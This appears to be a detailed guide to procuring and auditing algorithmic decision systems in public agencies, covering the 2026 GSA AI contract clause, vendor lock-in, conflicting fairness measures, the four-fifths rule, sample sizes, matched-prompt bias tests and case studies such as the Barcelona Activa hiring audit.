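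Open formats, documented interfaces and separable modules lower the cost of moving. An open format is one whose rules anyone can read and use without a licence, such as JSON, the format of the log entry above. A documented interface is a published set of instructions by which one program can send requests to another. With one, the county's engineer can write a short script that scores 10,000 test claims overnight, and can later use the same script to test a competitor's product. Separable modules are parts that an agency can buy, switch off and replace individually. If the fraud score and the case files can't be separated, the county has to move ten years of files to replace the score.

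A common log schema gives every vendor the same field names with the same meanings. The meanings are harder to standardize. One vendor might mark a claim as "flagged" when its score crosses the threshold, and another only when an investigator opens it, so the two vendors' flags would not be comparable. If six counties that share an audit team adopt one schema, the team can write its analysis once and use it for all of them.

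A vendor can keep a promise to export data and still make the result unusable, for instance by supplying thousands of PDF files with no links between a claimant, a claim and a decision. GSA's March draft addressed this well by requiring exports to be in an open, machine-readable format, preserve the relationships between records, and be complete enough to rebuild them in a separate system. But it let the parties to an individual order agree to revise this term and the one on changes, though not the government's testing rights. A vendor could therefore persuade a customer in a hurry to give up portability.

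Under M-25-22, AI contracts must address protection against vendor lock-in, such as portable data and models, transfer of the vendor's knowledge, rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent pricing. Agencies are supposed to start the handover as soon as they decide not to extend a contract.

Privacy terms can work against an auditor when a contract ends. GSA's contractors must then permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects residents, but it could also destroy the evidence needed to investigate a discrimination complaint that arrives six months later. The county should export its logs and check that it can read them before it lets the vendor delete anything. It should also do a trial export in the first year, when the vendor still has a reason to fix any problems.

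### How GSA's clause changed in 2026

GSA rewrote its clause twice after public comment. The final version is a class deviation, which is a departure from the agency's normal regulations. It takes effect before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI of all kinds, in GSA's main purchasing schedule | Language models that process government data, in all GSA contracts | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
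| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as an example of dogma | Required, without that example | Mostly gone; reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for those that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
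| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs | No cap | A cap, and only after notice and a failure to repair | Up to 25% of the order |

Bias audits lost the most in June, when GSA narrowed the clause to language models. This excluded risk scores and most face recognition systems, the systems with the best-documented bias problems. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the same draft extended the clause from schedule contracts to every contract GSA administers. The final text also extended coverage to language-model features in document and productivity software, which matters because such features often arrive without a purchase.

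Most of the objections concerned other subjects. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major complaints about the June draft, including its political-neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir called for GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also opposed the neutrality rules. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the near-removal of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The requirement survives in part, because the executive order on ideological bias still binds agencies,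 and contractors must still document on request how they test for such bias.

The final text still gives the government the right to test for "bias". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports such tests but objects that the right appears in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she says people could interpret very differently.

The government's duty to explain itself also grew. Under the March draft, it had no obligation to show contractors its benchmarks or methods. The June draft added that an agency seeking to end a contract over non-compliance must disclose enough for the contractor to understand the reason and try to fix the problem. A bias audit needs a similar compromise. The vendor has to see some failed cases to fix the fault, but the retest is worthless if it has seen all the test cases. The county can hand over half of the cases and keep the rest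 for the retest.

### Strict terms and small vendors

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the federal government, opposed the March draft, arguing that unnecessarily burdensome requirements drive companies out of the market. Its members would clearly benefit from lighter rules, but the argument has some merit because most of these terms have a fixed cost. If a test copy and a proper log cost $30,000 to build, a vendor with 300 customers can recover that with $100 from each, while a vendor with three customers needs $10,000 from each. Strict terms could therefore reduce the number of bidders and make the county more dependent on a few large companies, which would worsen lock-in.

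To reduce this effect, agencies should match the terms to the stakes, so that a company selling a meeting transcriber doesn't have to supply the records required for a fraud score. The county can pay for the log and the test copy as a separate item, which helps a small firm more than a large one. Agencies can also agree on the same wording, so that a vendor that has built a log format for one county can sell it to the next at almost no extra cost. The GovAI Coalition publishes a template agreement that its members can use alongside the FactSheet. If an agency also attaches the completed FactSheet to the contract, a false answer becomes a breach.

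Small vendors may even be easier to bargain with, because a county is an important customer to a company with three clients, while a national supplier can tell it to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. There is no good count of vendors that have left the government market over audit terms. If a system can cost people their rent money, losing a bidder that can't produce a list of the system's decisions seems acceptable.

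### Why rights on paper go unused

An agency can have good contract terms and still not enforce them, as the immigration service did with its private detention centre. An audit right is even easier to neglect, because unequal error rates are invisible until somebody calculates them.

Some of the reasons audit rights go unused are mundane. The lawyer who negotiated the right moves on, and the manager who takes over the contract may never read it. Using the right costs money from this year's budget, and it can strain relations with a vendor whose help the office needs every week. An official may also suspect that an unwelcome finding will create work but give the office no power to fix the problem, which is often true under lock-in. GSA's clause has been mandatory for less than two months, so there is no record yet of agencies using or ignoring it.

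In-house capacity matters even more. Zava writes that "without your own suite [of test cases], an evaluation window is just a countdown." Zava recommends exercising each right during the pilot, by running a real test on the live service and retrieving a real log, and checking what is missing. A right that doesn't work during the pilot, when the vendor is trying hardest to please, is unlikely to work later.

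The county can also write the contract so that using its right to audit is routine. The contract can put the date of the first audit in the schedule of work, next to the training sessions, and name the job title of the official who must arrange it. It can also require the vendor to deliver its logs every month without a request. If the county holds back 5% of each payment until the logs arrive, the finance office will notice a missing log even when the audit team is busy.

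## Carrying out the audit

Suppose the county got the contract terms it wanted and now has a year of logs from its fraud score and a test copy of its résumé ranker. With that much data, an auditor who looks long enough can find a measure, group or month that makes almost any system look fair, and another that makes it look terrible. Before opening the logs, the team should therefore write and date a plan of what it will test and send a copy to someone outside the benefits office.

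### Name the decision, the harm and the groups

The plan should describe the decision in terms of what happens to a person. With the fraud score, an investigator opens a case, and a claimant whose claim was correct may wait weeks for rent money. With the ranker, a recruiter never opens someone's application. If the plan refers only to "the algorithm", the auditor can later pick whichever part gives the best result. This could happen under New York City's hiring law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Two auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same employer and both comply.

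Discrimination law provides the obvious ways to group people, such as by sex, race, age and disability, and caseworkers can often suggest others. In the food-stamp case, a comparison by race might well have missed the problem, because the East African families were probably a small share of Black shoppers.

The team also has to choose a comparison population. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) gives the example of a fire service that recruits from all over New York City to serve Brooklyn. An auditor could compare the firefighters with the men and women of Brooklyn or with those of the whole city, and the two comparisons might lead to different conclusions. For the county's ranker, the natural comparison is with everyone who applied, but that leaves out anyone the advertisement never reached.

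Each extra group raises the risk of a false alarm. If a system treats everyone alike and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a gap, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.25%, but this also makes real gaps harder to detect. The plan should therefore name four or five main comparisons, and the team should treat anything else it notices as a lead to test on fresh data.

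### Why fairness measures conflict

Take a fraud score that performs equally well in two groups by two sensible standards. In both groups, 60% of the claims it flags are faulty (its precision), and it catches 60% of the faulty claims (its detection rate). But half the claims in Group C are faulty, against a fifth in Group D. The figures are invented:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
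| Faulty claims | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and faulty | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but correct | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Someone in Group C with a correct claim is four times as likely to be investigated as someone in the other group with a correct claim, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

No amount of tuning removes the conflict. Let *p* be the share of claims that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *q* the precision. Out of *N* claims, the system correctly flags *pdN*. For each of those it wrongly flags (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* others. Dividing the wrongly flagged claims by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct ones gives

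false positive rate = *d* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

When *d* and *q* are the same in both groups, any difference in their false positive rates comes from *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 1 in Group C and 0.25 in Group D. The rates can match only if the groups have the same share of faulty claims or the system never flags a correct claim.

If the vendor cut Group C's false positives to 10% while still catching 300 faulty claims, the system would flag 350 people in that group, and 86% of those flags would be correct. The figure for Group D would remain 60%, so an investigator could trust a flag more in Group C than in Group D.

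### Choosing which measure comes first

The choice should depend on what a mistake does to someone, and on whether the agency can trust its record of the truth.

If the output brings a burden, such as an investigation or a police stop, the false positive rate should usually come first, because it measures the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong. If the output brings help, the false negative rate matters more, because the worst mistake is to miss someone who needed it. If staff read the score as a probability, as a judge may with a reoffending score, calibration is also important, because a "7" that means a different likelihood of reoffending for different groups will mislead the judge.

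Overall accuracy is a poor measure in all these cases because it can hide opposite errors. Zick and colleagues describe a reoffending score that is wrong equally often about Black and white people, but wrongly rates Black people as high risk and white people as low risk.

In hiring, the agency rarely knows which applicants would have done the job well, because it never sees how the ones it rejected would have performed. The impact ratio can be calculated without that information, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives this as an understandable reason why New York chose it. The same paper calls the ratio misleading when used alone. For example, a ranking tool could shortlist men on merit and women at random, and still score a perfect 1.0 because it selected both at the same rate.

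A claimant in Group C who filled in the form correctly is put at a disadvantage by what other people in the group did, and the county would have to defend that to the claimant. Some people will object that the 40% in Group C only reflects the larger number of faulty claims there. They are right about the arithmetic, and their objection is stronger if the alternative is to miss many more faulty claims, which also costs somebody money. Senior officials should make this choice, in writing, and the audit should publish the other measures beside the main one so that readers can disagree.

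### The four-fifths benchmark

The plan also needs a threshold for a closer look. Many auditors use 0.80, from the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted with other agencies in 1978.

The guidelines (EEOC, 2024) contain exceptions that audit reports often leave out. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact on a group if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, and explicitly exclude duties under age and disability discrimination laws. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* adds that the rule isn't a suitable test statistic, and that significance tests now carry more weight.

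The ratio can also mislead when the outcome is a burden, such as an investigation. In the county's first set of invented figures, the score flagged 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B. If the vendor counts the people who were not flagged, the rates are 90% and 80%, the ratio is 0.89, and the system passes, even though Group B is investigated at twice the rate of Group A. An agency should always calculate the ratio on the harmful outcome.

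The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. By October a proposal to withdraw them had reached the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, and that the EEOC said the change wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The opinion doesn't amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), so a county can still be sued over a gap that federal enforcers no longer pursue.

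0.80 seems reasonable as a signal to investigate and bad as a pass mark. For the county, the plan might look like this:

| | Fraud score | Résumé ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Investigator opens a case | Recruiter never opens the application |
| Main harm | Delay for someone with a correct claim | Loss of a chance at the job |
| Main comparisons | Sex, age band, first language, disability | Sex, race, age band |
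| Main measure | False positive rate | Impact ratio |
| Signal for a closer look | A rate 1.5 times the reference group's | A ratio below 0.80, or an interval that excludes 1 |
| Also published | Selection, false negative and calibration figures | Average rank, matched tests |

### Check what the system predicts

An audit can measure the wrong thing precisely. *Creating Auditing Tools for AI Equity* (Jackson and Mustafa, 2023) cites commercial algorithms that guided health decisions for about 200 million Americans a year and cut the number of Black patients identified as needing extra care by more than half. UnitedHealth Group sold hospitals one that gave similar risk scores to white patients and to much sicker Black patients. Like the medical system in Zick and colleagues' example, it used spending on care to estimate illness. Researchers found that a single change could reduce the bias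 by 84%.

The test that exposed this is easy to copy. The auditor takes people with the same score and compares groups on a separate measure of what the agency really cares about. In the health case, that measure was how ill the patients were. The county could get such a measure by asking experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of claims without seeing the scores.

Staff should also check how the vendor's training data defines "faulty". If it includes every claim that a caseworker corrected, the score will flag people who struggle with English forms, even if they were owed every dollar they claimed. The false positive rate won't reveal this, because those claims are labeled faulty. Staff need to re-sort a few hundred of the claims labeled faulty into fraud, honest mistakes that changed the payment, and mistakes that changed nothing.

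The vendor may have trained the ranker to find applicants who resemble past hires. If so, the ranker can be highly accurate while only repeating what recruiters did before.

### When nobody recorded the group

Most agencies know claimants' ages and often their sex. They know much less about race, religion or disability, and in Europe the law restricts the collection of such data. (Age and gender are not among the European Union's "special categories" of sensitive data, so a European auditor can usually begin there.)

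The best way to get demographic data is to ask people for it on a separate form after the decision, and to explain why it is needed. Many won't answer, as Britain's benefits department found. The auditor should then report how many answers are missing and how much they could change the result, by calculating upper and lower limits as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits.

Another public body may already hold the data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the system that the Dutch student-grant agency used from 2012 to 2023 to pick students for checks. The system scored more than 350,000 students using a simple set of rules, which gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. The agency suspected such students of claiming the grant for living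 away from home while living with family. None of the rules mentioned ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background got high scores more often, and nobody noticed for over ten years. In 2024 the minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

The agency had no records of its own on migration background. For the original audit in 2023, the national statistics office supplied totals, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any student's origins. This is probably the safest arrangement in a country with a good population register. The United States doesn't have one, but a state that already holds demographic data for another programme could also supply totals if the law allows it.

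Holstege and colleagues then tested what an auditor could find without any group data. Their software starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster whose results vary most into groups of people with similar characteristics. It then checks whether the most unusual cluster differs from everyone else by more than chance. Because a search like this will always find a cluster that looks unusual, the software forms the clusters on one part of the data and tests them on another, with the Bonferroni correction. In the Dutch data, the cluster with the most high-risk scores contained more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50.

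The researchers consider this a success because the cluster matches the students known to have suffered. The success is weaker than it sounds, because the cluster largely describes the rule itself, which anybody could have read. Someone still had to know from outside the software that vocational students who live near their parents more often have a migration background. The method looks more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read. The researchers call it a starting point for human experts.

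Auditors can also guess people's race from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 24% and 30%, and a fifth of the people the auditor puts in each group belong in the other. If those errors are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates are 25.2% and 28.8%, and the ratio between them rises from 0.80 to 0.88. In Europe, the guesses may also count as sensitive data.

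*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act. It lets makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't do, restrict re-use of the sensitive data, secure it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a also covers organisations that use such systems, but only in what *Digital omnibus on AI the trilogue deal is done* (2026) describes as narrowly defined high-impact scenarios. An agency should get legal advice before assuming it qualifies.

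American policy is moving towards fewer records. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the reports in which employers, including state and local governments, count their staff by race and sex (EEOC, 2026). Those reports cover only staff, so a county could still survey the applicants its ranker scores, but it would lose a useful outside comparison. Until now, employers who keep no data on applicants have run a risk, because the 1978 guidelines let enforcers infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer has too few people from a group.

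Whatever the source, the group data should stay with the auditors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an audit system for recruitment software and keeps group data out of the part that scores people. The county can do the same by keeping its group data in the separate table it matches to the log.

### Test each stage: the Barcelona audit

People usually pass through several steps before a decision is made about them, and overall results that look fair can hide an unfair step. The fullest public example is Galdón-Clavell's 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Eticas, an audit firm, carried it out as part of an EU-funded research project, so neither the vendor nor one of its customers chose the auditor to get a good result. But Eticas sells audits, so it has some interest in showing that simpler audits miss problems.

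The team analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. It divided the hiring process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses keywords and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer decides whom to hire.

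Measured from end to end, men and women did about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The shortlists told a different story:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
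| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women fared worse in the better jobs. The agency also matched them to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

Under the 1978 American guidelines, enforcers usually don't expect an employer to examine the parts of a process if the whole shows no adverse impact. This "bottom line" policy saves work, but in Barcelona it would have ended the inquiry at the overall figures of 51.5% and 49.8%.

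Nobody could say which step caused the gap, partly because the vendor kept its matching logic secret. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, who was missing from the search results, or why a candidate didn't make the shortlist. The data also contain no qualifications or work experience, so the audit can't establish whether women lost out to equally qualified men.

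Some of the paper's other findings need more caution than it gives them. It reports that candidates over 55 were "entirely absent", although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and its abstract calls this age-related exclusion. Discrimination rarely removes a group completely from nearly half a million entries, but a database that cut off ages at 55, or a cleaning step that deleted older people, easily would. The paper mentions this possibility but still counts the absence among its five main disparities. Asking whoever exported the data might have settled the question.

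Several numbers also don't fit together:

- The paper says 24% of records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000. It also says there were more than 240,000 entries for men and as many for women, which makes at least 480,000.
- It gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and says that employers received 0.077% of them. One person in 242 is already 0.4%.
- It puts men's overall shortlisting rate at 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. An average can't exceed all its parts, so the salary comparison must leave out many entries, perhaps vacancies with no stated pay.

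The paper omits the number of people hired, so a reader can't judge how reliable the finding of overall parity is. The shares imply a ratio of about 0.93, which could be chance or a modest real gap. The paper's significance tests appear to treat each entry as a separate person, although one candidate can appear for dozens of vacancies, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The ratio of 0.786 is an average over five years in which the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3.

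The shortlisting gap in full-time and mid-salary jobs is probably real, since it is based on large numbers and appears whether the vacancies are divided by hours or by salary. The other findings are worth checking for Barcelona Activa.

### Report how uncertain the result is

Suppose the ranker shortlists 48 of 200 women and 240 of 800 men. The selection rates are 24% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.80. A different 1,000 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio, so the auditor needs a range for the ratio.

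The usual calculation works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/240 − 1/800) = 0.137.

For a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies the standard error of the log ratio by 1.96 to get 0.268, then divides and multiplies 0.80 by *e*^0.268, which is 1.31. The interval runs from 0.61 to 1.05. The data are therefore consistent with a ranker that shortlists women at about three-fifths of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women. Because the test is inconclusive, reporting either "0.80, pass" or "no significant difference" would be misleading.

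With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.73 and 0.87. The auditor can now rule out equal treatment. But the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.80, so even 10,000 applicants are too few to show whether the ranker meets the four-fifths benchmark.

The team should do this arithmetic before the audit to find out whether the audit can succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 24% and 30%, the team needs about 860 people in each group. The county's own ranker is harder to test because recruiters read only about a tenth of the applications. At rates of 8% and 10%, which also give a ratio of 0.80, the team would need around 3,200 people in each group. With 900 applicants a year, split evenly between the two groups, that would take seven years.

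The county has better options than waiting. The 1978 guidelines suggest combining evidence from a longer period or from other places that use the same procedure in similar circumstances. The auditor can also compare where men and women fall in the whole ranking, which covers all 900 applicants instead of the 90 whose applications somebody read. The team can also make its own test cases.

A finding should always give the counts along with the ratio and the interval: "48 of 200 women and 240 of 800 men; ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.61 to 1.05; inconclusive." The interval accounts only for chance, not for missing records, biased outcomes or a badly chosen comparison, which can easily cause larger errors.

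### Matched prompts for language models

Many newer products send each case to a large language model with written instructions, such as "rate this applicant from 1 to 10". The model may give a different answer each time it gets the same request, which makes an audit noisier. But an auditor can also run an experiment that isn't possible with real people, by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed.

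A matched-prompt test works as follows:

1. Take real cases from the agency's files and remove anything that identifies the person. Invented résumés tend to be too tidy.
2. Make two versions of each that differ only in a group marker, such as a first name, a pronoun or a women's sports club. For age, shift all the dates together so that the length of experience stays the same.
3. Use many names for each group. A single name also hints at someone's age, class and religion.
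4. Run both versions through the finished product, with the instructions, settings and model version that staff use. Start a fresh session each time, so that one answer can't influence the next.
5. Repeat every version many times.
6. As a control, swap names within the same group. Any difference this produces is noise.

Running each version of a résumé many times makes a small gap easier to detect. Suppose the team tests 200 résumés, each in one version with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the product shortlists 34% of the men's versions and 31% of the women's. If each answer is close to a random draw at those rates, one run per version gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, three times the size of the gap. Twenty runs per version, or 8,000 requests in all, reduce the margin to about 2 points, which would put the gap between about 1 and 5 points.

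An auditor can't make up for having too few résumés by running each one more times, because a thousand runs on one résumé show only how the product treats that résumé. If the gap is large for nurses and absent for accountants, the auditor needs many résumés from both occupations, and should calculate the confidence interval across résumés rather than runs.

The agency also has to decide how big a difference must be before someone reviews it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* warns that a low threshold gives human reviewers too many cases, while a high one misses harm. The paper found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, so it recommends setting a new one for each deployment, using a sample that people have already labelled.

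Chatbots need a different scoring method. If residents ask a chatbot whether they qualify for housing support, the auditor can write the same question in standard English, in a regional dialect and in the English of someone still learning it. Two people who can't see which version produced an answer then mark whether it was right and whether it left out anything the resident needed. A second language model could mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it may share the chatbot's bias, so people should check a sample of its marks. The tests for political bias the White House budget office suggests to agencies use the same pairing technique, so a team that has built one kind of test can build the other at little extra cost.

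Matched prompts show whether the product reacts to the marker, but they miss differences that run through the rest of a person's record. A ranker that ignores names but marks down every career break will pass the test and still reject more mothers, which only selection rates among real applicants can reveal. Selection rates, however, can miss a penalty on women's names if the women who apply have stronger résumés that make up the difference in the totals. An agency that can afford both tests should run them.

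### What black-box access can and cannot show

An auditor needs only black-box access and the agency's own records to measure gaps between groups. The auditor can also change one fact at a time to see which facts affect the score and by how much.

An auditor with only black-box access can't tell why a fact matters, where the model learned it, or which outcome the vendor trained the model to predict, although a mismatch like the one in the health case may give a hint about the outcome. The auditor can also miss errors that affect only rare combinations of traits. If the score is wrong only for widowed claimants with foreign pensions, and the test set has none, the auditor will report no problem. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access alone is too little for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need to see inside the model and the organisation around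 it.

Jackson and Mustafa instead conclude from the limits on outsiders that government should supply standard tools and let developers run the audits, because applications vary widely and developers know their own best. Their argument is fair for finding the cause of a fault, but developers normally can't see the local cases and decisions needed to detect the fault.

Some kinds of black-box access also reveal much more than others. The Barcelona team worked from five years of stored records, so it could see who reached the shortlist but couldn't separate the platform's influence from the analyst's. With a test copy of TalentClue, the team could have entered pairs of profiles that differed only in sex, run an analyst's usual search, and checked whether the man ranked higher. That would have taken perhaps a few days, and the vendor could have kept its matching logic secret.

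## Acting on the findings and checking the system after purchase

Suppose the audit confirms that the county's fraud score wrongly flags people in Group B about twice as often as people in Group A. The county could respond in several ways, each of which needs different evidence and a different degree of control over the system.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Control the agency needs |
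|---|---|---|
| Reject the bid | A gap on the agency's own past cases, if the tender announced that error rates by group would count | Only the freedom not to sign |
| Require a repair | A gap, and some idea of its cause | A vendor that will cooperate or a contract that compels it, plus a test copy |
| Change the threshold | Error rates by group at several thresholds | Control of the setting, and a way to stop staff changing it back |
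| Change what staff do | Logs or file checks showing that staff add to errors or fail to catch them | Authority over staff, but nothing from the vendor |
| Restrict the use | A gap confined to certain cases, such as claims in one language | A way to route those cases around the system |
| Suspend | A credible sign of serious harm, even if its size is uncertain | A right to stop, and another way to do the work |
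| Terminate | A failed repair, or a product that predicts the wrong thing | An exit the agency can afford, and its own data |

An agency needs the least evidence to reject a system before it signs a contract, because no vendor has a right to the sale. It needs less evidence to suspend a system than to end the contract, because it can reverse a suspension.

Essex Police suspended its live face recognition on mixed evidence. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the force commissioned University of Cambridge academics, who had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans. The system found about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely picked out anyone else. But it was more likely to find men than women, and significantly more likely to find Black participants than others. Another evaluation found no statistically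 significant differences by gender or ethnicity, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. But detection rates in that evaluation still ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, so it is weak evidence of equal treatment. A pause seems a reasonable response to these results, but they would hardly justify ending a contract.

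Suspension can leave more faulty claims undetected and subject more correct claims to investigation. If the county's claims resemble the first invented table, the score sends 1,800 of 12,000 claims a year to investigators, who find that half (900) are faulty. If the county picked 1,800 claims at random, it would find only about 210 faulty ones and would investigate 15% of the correct claims in Group B, up from 11.6% now. To bring Group B's rate down to Group A's present 5.5%, the county could open only about 660 cases a year, and would find fewer than 80 faulty claims. The county should work out these effects before an emergency.

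A threshold is easy to change and easy to change back, as British police did with their database searches. For live face recognition, the Home Office adopted the threshold of 0.64 that the National Physical Laboratory recommended, but police can lower it without judicial oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that some live systems use 0.6. At that setting, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so a lower threshold isn't necessarily reckless. But an agency that relies on a threshold as its remedy should require a senior official's written approval for any change.

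Changing what staff do is the hardest remedy to verify. After the laboratory found bias in the police database searches, police reissued training on manual safeguards and the Home Office asked for an inspection, according to the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found some investigators still made too few checks before acting on a possible match. Some users also uploaded blurred photographs or ones with several faces. These findings don't show whether the training helped, but it clearly wasn't enough.

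### When an agency can change only the outputs

An agency that can't get a system repaired may try to adjust its outputs instead. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to do this with data from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy early warning systems to predict which new students may not finish, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's own system, which came from a vendor's platform, so they built a replica using the same general type of model. They treated the replica as sealed and applied all six methods without inspecting or retraining it.

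They had 168,550 records of students entering their first semester. They used about half to train the replica, a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up the six methods, and the remaining 42,138 only for the final test.

In the paper, "positive" means the model predicts success. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who gets no call from an adviser, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The table below converts the results into flags, where a flag is an offer of help. "Missed" is the share of unsuccessful students whom the system didn't flag.

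| Method | Flagged: domestic / international | Missed: domestic / international | Missed: women / men | Predictions changed: residency / gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated scores) | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% | 56.1% / 40.6% | – |
| GetFair | 20.6% / 8.4% | 49.9% / 56.4% | 60.9% / 45.0% | 942 / 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24.4% / 8.4% | 43.8% / 56.3% | 56.1% / 40.6% | 0 / 0 |
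| Reject option | 28.7% / 7.9% | 38.4% / 58.2% | 49.6% / 34.1% | 1,141 / 1,688 |
| Modification with bias scores (MBS) | 24.4% / 8.8% | 43.8% / 55.1% | 83.7% / 73.4% | 76 / 4,842 |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% / 4.4% | 43.8% / 77.3% | 56.1% / 40.6% | 706 / 0 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) | 53.0% / 56.4% | 16.4% / 8.7% | 12.1% / 11.8% | 15,485 / 14,329 |

GetFair looks for one better cut-off for everyone. It narrowed the gap in flags between domestic and international students from 16 points to 12, but only by flagging fewer domestic students, so it missed more struggling domestic students. Decoupled classifiers, which adjust the scores separately for each group, changed almost nothing.

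MBS flips the predictions that seem most closely tied to group membership. Before MBS was applied, the replica's rate of wrongly flagging successful students was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. MBS cut that gap to 0.3 points by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the system missed 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the figure on the college's dashboard improves while students who need help stop getting it.

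GBCP sets a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of each group is predicted to succeed. This made the groups' flag rates similar and missed few struggling students, but it flagged more than half of all students. The researchers estimate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

The other two methods widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. The reject option relabels students near the cut-off in favour of a group it treats as deprived. Bias mitigation uses a stand-in model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then corrects the predictions that seem most biased. The researchers' versions of both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. Here that was international students,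 although the replica already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 21 with the reject option and 20 with bias mitigation.

McConvey and colleagues describe this as favouring a group that was already advantaged. That is true of the predictions, but students predicted to succeed are not offered help. Measured by the share of struggling students the system missed, bias mitigation harmed the international students it was supposed to help. That share was already higher for them than for other students, and mitigation raised it from 56% to 77%.

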